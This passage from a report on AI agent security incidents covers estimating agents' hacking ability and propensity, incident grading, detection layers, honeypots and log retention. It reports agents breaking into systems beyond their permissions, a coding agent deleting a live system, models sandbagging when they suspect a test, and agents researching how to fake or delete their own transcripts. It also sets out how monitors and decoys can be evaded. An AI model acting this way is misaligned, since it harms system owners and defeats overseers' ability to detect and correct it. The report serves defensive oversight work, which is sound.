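The rerun is the most informative step because it tests the same agent on the same task against a stronger target. As the earlier worked example showed, an observer should learn much more from an agent's behaviour when crude methods fail. Investigators also need some reruns with the original method still available to tell how often the agent would have attacked in the first place.

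Suppose a logistics company uses an agent to write weekly reports. The agent needs data from the payroll database, which it has no permission to open. It guesses the administrator's password, which is still the default, and copies everyone's salary into the report. The figures below are invented, and the levels use the earlier 1-to-10 scale.

The investigators find no easier way into the database than the default password, so the break-in required a sophistication of 1. It shows only that the agent's maximum sophistication is at least 1.

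According to the log, the agent first tried its own login, then asked the help desk for access and got no reply. It then tried three common passwords, and the third one worked. It never looked for a software flaw, but it didn't need to. The investigators also searched the agent's 4,000 earlier runs. In 11 of them, the agent lacked access it needed and could have gained it with a default password, but didn't try. So the agent attacked in 1 of 12 opportunities, or about 8%, which is a far more worrying rate than 1 in 4,001 runs.

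Next, they rerun the task 40 times in a sealed copy with the default password still in place. The agent guesses it in 6 runs, or 15%. In another 40 runs with a strong password, the agent again starts guessing in 6. It gives up in 4 of these, but in the other 2 it gets in through a well-known flaw in the reporting software, which is a level 4 method. After the investigators fix that flaw too, the agent doesn't get in during any of 40 more runs.

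Stopping there would put the ceiling too low, at 4. When evaluators tell the same model to attack the copy, with its safeguards off and a budget of 70 million tokens, it finds an unknown level 8 flaw in 7 of 10 attempts. With the 2 million tokens the company allows, it finds the flaw in none of 10.

| Estimate | Before the incident | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Unknown | At least 8 with a large budget |
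| Propensity | Assumed to be close to zero | About 15% when the agent lacks access it needs, plausibly 6% to 30% |
| Exposure | Only databases it had permission to open | Also any database with a default password |

The company can fix the passwords the same day, but the agent would still try to break in about one time in seven when it lacks access, and a small token budget may be all that keeps the attempts crude. If the company plans to raise the budget so that the agent can write longer reports, it should first address the agent's tendency to attempt break-ins.

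If the model had never got past level 4 in the elicited test, even with 70 million tokens, the investigators would have had good reason to think that its crude methods were close to the best it could do.

Most companies would have to rely on published tests of the same model for the comparison, but they can usually read the log, check the passwords and repeat the task on a copy themselves.

### Grading incidents by method, outcome or setting

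Organisations that grade incidents have to decide what the grade should measure. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5:

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
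| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and there is harm at scale |

The lower levels depend mainly on the setting and how far the problem has spread, and outcomes matter more at the top levels. The sophistication of the method hardly affects the level.

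In August, IST placed three very different cases at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins, and the attempt by an agent in AISI's test to trick a software maintainer. IST considered the AISI case the most concerning and found three indicators in it. IST lists three indicators in a single case as one of the features of Level 4, but its description of that level also includes widespread incidents.

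It makes sense for a warning system to give these cases the same level, because a government deciding whether the threat deserves attention needs to know that agents have begun to act against real systems, whatever technique they used. But the level doesn't distinguish a guessed password from a zero-day, and someone deciding which defences would hold needs to know which was used.

IST also asks whether the incidents mean that two leading AI companies have crossed a shared capability threshold. Evaluators can't answer that question with IST's own scale, because a model that beats a hardened network on an evaluator's instructions hasn't displayed any of the seven indicators. The Zero Energy results therefore wouldn't change the warning level.

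OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by capability. One criterion for "Critical", its top cyber rating, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models. Crude incidents, however many there are, would not be a reason to lower it.

Grades based on outcomes depend heavily on luck. If the registry had taken a day instead of an hour to remove Mythos 5's malicious package, many more than 15 systems might have run it, even though the agent and its method would have been the same. METR's ratings for overreach and deceptiveness avoid this problem because they are based on what the agent did, but they don't measure skill or harm.

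A single grade can't convey everything evaluators need to know, so an incident report would be more useful if it separately recorded the setting, the harm, the method and the simplest method that would have worked. Investigators most often leave out the last of these, and without it readers can't tell whether the agent used a crude method because it was incapable of a better one or because the target didn't require one.

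### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its propensity to misbehave is harder to estimate, and the error could go either way. The model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it expects evaluators to be watching, or worse if it believes nothing around it is real, which may have happened with some of Anthropic's models. Evaluators could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But if it mentions a test in 96% of runs, only about 40 in 1,000 would be left for the second group, and those might differ in other ways too.

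A model that suspects it is being tested may also underperform on purpose, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the most it can do. If it breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, it may have been holding back. This is another reason to treat the results of elicitation as lower bounds.

Even if a model never suspected a test, a low rate of misbehaviour would be evidence only about its propensity to misbehave, not about its capability. Astra's good record of staying within its authorised scope doesn't make its success on Zero Energy weaker evidence of what it can do. That success also isn't evidence that Astra would attack a company on its own initiative, because AISI had told it to attack.

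### The cost of suspecting hidden skill everywhere

Most everyday incidents involve an agent that overlooked an ordinary hazard, and the right response is usually to fix the hazard. An evaluator who accepts the points above may overestimate the threat and treat every guessed password as the work of an expert hacker.

Evaluators also don't need to look for hidden skill in each incident, because the ceiling on skill depends on the model and the software around it. If one model causes 300 crude incidents, evaluators need to elicit its abilities only once. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000 in computing. The larger expense is building a suitable test network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure one such network, Zero Energy.

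False alarms also damage credibility. Evaluators who announce hidden skill after every crude incident, and can rarely back it up, will make it easier for people to dismiss the cases in which an elicited test has found it. IST complained in August that analyses of the incidents had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive. The consultancy Public Digital (2026), for instance, called what happened in AISI's test "far more mundane" than AI going rogue, which is a fair point about the circumstances of the test.

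The full procedure is worth the effort when nobody has properly tested the model, when the agent escalated after a method failed, or when it used a method more advanced than any it had managed in tests. In other cases, investigators can close the opening the agent used, check for similar ones, and add the incident to the propensity count.

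## Where detection effort should go

An owner who fixes every weakness in advance will spend money on some that nobody would have attacked. In a short account of their 2009 paper *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) explain when it makes sense to wait and let attackers reveal which weaknesses matter. Waiting works only if the owner notices the attacks, so the argument applies to detection as well as repairs.

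### When waiting makes sense

In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces a list of possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows exactly. They then play in rounds:

1. The defender decides which defences to buy.
2. The attacker finds the cheapest attack still open and carries it out if it is profitable.
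3. The defender learns from the attack which weakness was cheapest to exploit and can close it in the next round.

In one example, there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker about $15,000, and each one after that about $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knew the attack costs exactly would buy 11 defences at once. The cheapest attack left would then cost $26,000, which isn't worthwhile for an attacker who gains no more than the defender loses.

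| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought if there is only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first if there are later chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A very uncertain defender who can buy defences only once buys none, because the money would probably protect the wrong things. If the same defender can buy more later, it starts with a few defences and adds others as attacks reveal the weak points. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting leads to more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%. If defences require a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them early.

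British banks went through something similar when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as they expected. But criminals then used cloned cards at foreign cash machines without the new protection, and fraud that didn't require the physical card, such as online fraud, rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks later issued devices that check PINs for online payments.

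Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that attackers are rational. Their defender starts out knowing none of the system's weaknesses and, after each attack, moves part of the budget to the route the attacker took. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed plan made with full knowledge of the system. For this to work, no single attack can be catastrophic, and the defender must be able to move money freely and see which route each attack took.

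AI agents make these conditions harder to meet, starting with the need to notice attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that fixing a weakness costs $10,000 and that there is a 10% chance that an agent will exploit it if the company waits. A break-in costs $25,000, and the company then has to pay for the fix as well. Waiting costs 10% of $35,000, or $3,500 on average, so the company should wait. But if it notices only one break-in in four and the agent keeps breaking in, it will suffer four on average before it fixes the weakness. Waiting then costs 10% of $110,000, or $11,000 on average, so the company should make the fix at once.

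Waiting is also a poor rule if a single break-in could be very expensive. If each break-in cost $1 million, waiting would cost the company in the example about $101,000 on average, even if the company noticed the first one.

A fast attacker causes a different problem, which is that the company is exposed for more of the time. If a company takes a week to close a weakness and a human attacker then needs 30 days to find another, the company is exposed for 7 days out of every 37, or 19% of the time. If an agent finds the next weakness in a day, the company is exposed for 7 days out of every 8, or 88% of the time. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, its agents took about a day to get back online.

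Böhme and Moore also point out that their model leaves out the costs of insecurity to the public. This matters for companies that test agents, because the victims of the 2026 break-ins were mostly other organisations. A developer that waits to see what its agents attack may be saving money while others bear the losses.

Owners can reduce their uncertainty without waiting for a real attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to early security work that reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. An owner today could get some of the same benefit by having a capable agent attack a sealed copy of the system, which would reveal a weak link without any loss of data.

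### Closing the cheap methods

Default passwords, exposed credentials and test networks with an accidental internet connection played a part in most of the 2026 break-ins. Owners know how to fix all of these, and the fixes protect against agents of any ability, including those that attack by mistake, which is a strong case for making them first. The fixes also make the remaining incidents more informative, because an agent that gets past stronger defences has shown a higher minimum level of ability.

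But some agents will escalate, as some criminals changed methods after Microsoft blocked macros, and the new methods may be harder to notice. Suppose agents cause 100 crude incidents a year at a company, which notices 80 of them. The company then closes the easy routes. In 70 of the 100 cases the agent now gives up, and in the other 30 it gets in by a subtler method, which the company notices only 5% of the time. Total incidents fall from 100 to 30, but unnoticed incidents rise from 20 to about 28. To prevent that rise, the company would have to notice at least a third of the subtle incidents.

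Owners should therefore have some way to detect subtler methods before they close the crude ones. This rarely needs to delay an urgent fix, and a payroll database shouldn't stay open for months while engineers build a better detector. Its owner can replace the default password and set an alarm on the old one the same day. Nobody has a good reason to use the old password, so an attempt to log in with it is a useful warning. The owner should also start keeping detailed logs before the change, because unusual behaviour is hard to recognise without a record of what agents normally do.

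### Twenty chances to notice an attack

Long attacks give defenders many chances to notice them. If an attack takes 20 steps and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, they notice the attack 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the chance is 10% per step, they notice it 88% of the time.

They may notice too late, though. If they have a 5% chance of noticing the attack at each step, they have only a 40% chance of noticing it within the first ten steps, and an agent may have copied the data by the tenth.

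*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) applies similar reasoning to large numbers of attackers that learn from their failures. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Lohn puts the chance that any of them gets through unnoticed at less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

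These figures are too optimistic because Lohn's formula uses the average number of attempts for every attacker, and some will be lucky and need far fewer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets through unnoticed is about 99%. Doubling the detection rate would bring that down to about 1%, so Lohn is still right that a modest improvement in detection can make a large difference.

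A more serious problem is that the chances of detecting different steps are probably not independent. The same monitoring software often covers the whole attack, and if it can't recognise what an agent is doing at step 1, it may well miss step 20 for the same reason. Suppose each attack has 20 steps, and the software has a 10% chance of detecting each step in half of the attacks and no chance in the other half. The average is still 5% per step, but defenders detect only 44% of attacks instead of 64%. Doubling the per-step chance for the detectable half would raise the total only to 49%. A different detector that could detect some of the other half would help much more.

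Detection rates also differ from step to step. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses tests of security products to model an attack that starts with a phishing email and ends in a power grid's control network. Its method estimates how much extra detection at each step would help. Defenders can do about as well with uneven rates as with even ones. If they have a 10% chance of noticing each of ten steps and no chance of noticing another ten, they will notice 65% of attacks, about the same as with a 5% chance at all twenty. Uneven rates become dangerous if an agent finds a route made up mostly of unwatched steps.

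An attacker's speed also affects detection. In *Defense in Depth* (2019), the chance of noticing an attacker at a given defence depends on how long the attacker spends there. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder who spends a day on a step, they would notice the intruder 64% of the time over 20 such steps. An agent that takes an hour per step would finish in less than a day, and they would notice it only about 4% of the time.

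That calculation applies to defenders who check from time to time. Software that examines every command has the same number of chances to catch the agent however fast it works. When people do the checking, owners can slow the agent down. Lohn mentions requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of data transfers and locking accounts.

More sensitive detectors also raise more false alarms. If a company has 10,000 honest agent runs a day, each with 20 steps, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps would flag about 200 runs a day. Staff who spend their days dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenAI's monitoring raised a correct alert in June 2026, and the staff on call still let the test continue.

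### Layered detection

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose several layers of detection that work in different ways, because a single detector can miss a whole class of attacks. Their proposal relies partly on Lohn's calculations.

| Layer | What it asks | Proposed tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is acting? | A lasting digital ID for each agent | Attackers who run their own models won't use one |
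| Environment | What is it doing? | Decoys, and AI systems that sort alerts | Covers only one organisation |
| Information sharing | What are others seeing? | A common format for alerts and an international exchange | Companies may be unwilling or legally unable to share |

The proposal is mainly about people who use agents to attack others. These attackers can split an attack among several AI providers so that no provider sees all of it. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, two models combined succeeded at writing malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for the models on their own. Attackers can also keep changing their code. Google found malware that used an AI model to rewrite its source code every hour.

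Some of the layers, such as digital IDs, may work better against a company's own misbehaving agents, because the company controls the systems they run on. OpenAI had given its agents one shared login for Artifactory, so no one could tell from the login alone which agent had done what. Separate IDs would have made each agent's actions easier to trace, though an ID can't show whether those actions are authorised.

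AI systems that sort alerts could help people handle the many false alarms. In one exercise, such a system cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts people had to review. But a sorting system can dismiss a real attack, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that it might optimize for fewer alerts at the expense of accuracy. A company could test for this by staging attacks, as in the audits described earlier.

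### Decoys for agents

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that has no legitimate use. Anyone who touches it is probably doing something wrong, so it produces very few false alarms.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is a fake server on the open internet designed to distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary bots. It contains hidden instructions, which an agent may follow because it reads all the text it receives. It also measures response times, since an agent usually replies faster than a person. By December 2025, it had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen visitors had followed the instructions and counted as potential agents, and 3 of those had also replied fast enough to count as confirmed.

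Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the latest count, for early 2026, as more than 21 million attempts, still with 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed. The more than four million attempts since the previous count added no potential agents. This suggests that fully autonomous hacking agents were rare among the visitors to that server, but most of the traffic probably came from attackers scanning for easy, low-value targets. The count also predates the break-ins of 2026.

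Detection bias affects honeypots too. This one recognises only agents that follow its instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so a flat count of detected agents could mean that newer agents ignored the instructions. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. One hacking agent, Rouxii, identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and in 19% without that list.

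Newer decoys are designed to be more convincing. One system adds fake files and services in response to what the agent has done, and another gives fake answers that build on one another. Even an attacker who expects decoys may not avoid them. In the largest study of the question, all 120 professional testers, including those warned about decoys, interacted extensively with the ones on the network.

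Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a network of decoys that imitate AI systems. Some attackers had taken over exposed AI services and used them to run hacking agents against other targets. This is better evidence that criminals use such agents than Palisade's count is, but most of the attempts may have come from people or ordinary bots. Zenity also sells protection against these attacks.

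Decoys are well suited to catching agents that prefer easy methods. In Irregular's simulated company, for example, an agent searched scripts until it found an administrator's password. A fake password in the same place would have raised an alarm when the agent used it. The decoy mustn't look too easy, though, since a capable agent may become suspicious of a server with every well-known weakness.

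Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest building decoys with defences of varying difficulty, to measure what attackers can do in practice. If the decoys stand side by side, an agent that minimises effort will choose the easiest, and the result will again be only a low lower bound on its ability. Putting several defences in a row, with something the agent wants behind the last one, would be better because the agent would have to show more skill to get further.

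Anthropic uses the same idea in tests. Its system Siren puts agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them to misbehave, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). These tests can help estimate how often an agent would misbehave, but they don't catch agents misbehaving in real use.

### Looking for signs in public

Outsiders usually have no access to a company's logs. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study for the organisation Arcadia Impact, asked how they could still detect AI systems operating outside human control. Based on the research literature and interviews with 14 experts, they list 12 traces and rate each for feasibility and value. The 2026 incidents give some idea of how useful five of them would be:

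| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Relevance to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish | High | High | Cover only behaviour that users can see |
| Doing far more than the task needs, or using skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High | Fits some incidents well and others not at all |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Little help when the agent runs on its developer's own servers |
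| Unexpected connections or copies | Low without regulators' access | High | Fits the attack on Hugging Face |
| Constant activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Common in legitimate agents too |

Bollinger and colleagues say their approach complements other methods and can't detect a loss of control in real time on its own. They had no confirmed incidents to test it on when they published in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

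The experts interviewed consistently favoured the signs in the table's second row, including "state-level sophistication applied to trivial objectives". Even a highly skilled agent wouldn't show that sign against weak defences if it used no more effort than it needed.

Excessive activity differs from excessive skill because an agent can do far too much by crude means. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Anthropic model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets also did far more than its exercise required, using well-known techniques. Monitors should therefore record excessive activity and excessive skill separately, although the study lists them as a single trace.

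The attack on Hugging Face showed both signs, since hundreds of agents used several zero-days to try to pass a test, but the agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class showed neither. Excessive skill is therefore a good reason to investigate, though its absence is only weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents misbehave in 50 of 1,000 runs, and that excessive skill appears in 10 of those 50 and in 5 of the 950 harmless runs. Agents then misbehave in 10 of the 15 runs that show excessive skill (67%). They also misbehave in 40 of the 985 runs that don't show it (4.1%), which is only slightly below the 5% rate for all runs.

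The experts' advice is easier to defend for agents that can use advanced methods with little effort, because their easiest method may look very sophisticated to a person. Sophistication should also become a more useful sign as system owners close the easy routes, because capable agents will then need more of their skill to get in.

### Dividing the effort

Barth and colleagues' rule of moving money towards the routes attackers have used is sensible for known crude methods, but it assigns nothing to a route until the defender has seen an attack on it. A team that followed the rule strictly would never look for subtle methods it had not yet noticed, so defenders need to set aside some effort for those in advance.

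For a company that has just begun to give agents real access, a reasonable division might be:

| Work | At first | After closing the easy routes |
|---|---|---|
| Known crude methods: fixes, alarms and decoys | 50% | 20% |
| Unknown subtle methods: new detectors, staged attacks and random audits | 30% | 50% |
| Searches of old logs | 20% | 30% |

These percentages are judgement calls. Work on crude methods gets the largest share at first because the fixes take little effort and prevent harm immediately. Much of that work then becomes automatic, as with an alarm that goes off when someone uses an old password. The search for subtle methods gets a substantial share from the start because the company should have some of its new detectors running before it closes the easy routes. A company that could not survive one undetected theft should put more effort into that search from the start.

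Searches of old logs, like the one that turned up Anthropic's three break-ins, become more valuable as people discover new kinds of misbehaviour to look for. Public records can also help. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, used only public information and uncovered many previously unreported actions. For example, the agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test and tried to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. The investigators already knew about the attack, so their success doesn't show that they could have discovered it from public traces alone.

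A company can search only the logs it has kept. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins was about three months old when staff found it, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed it. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted 312 days on average before the flaws became public, which is a good reason to keep logs for well over a year.

The logs also have to be protected from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had done extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. A company should therefore copy each log, as the agent works, to a system the agent can't change.
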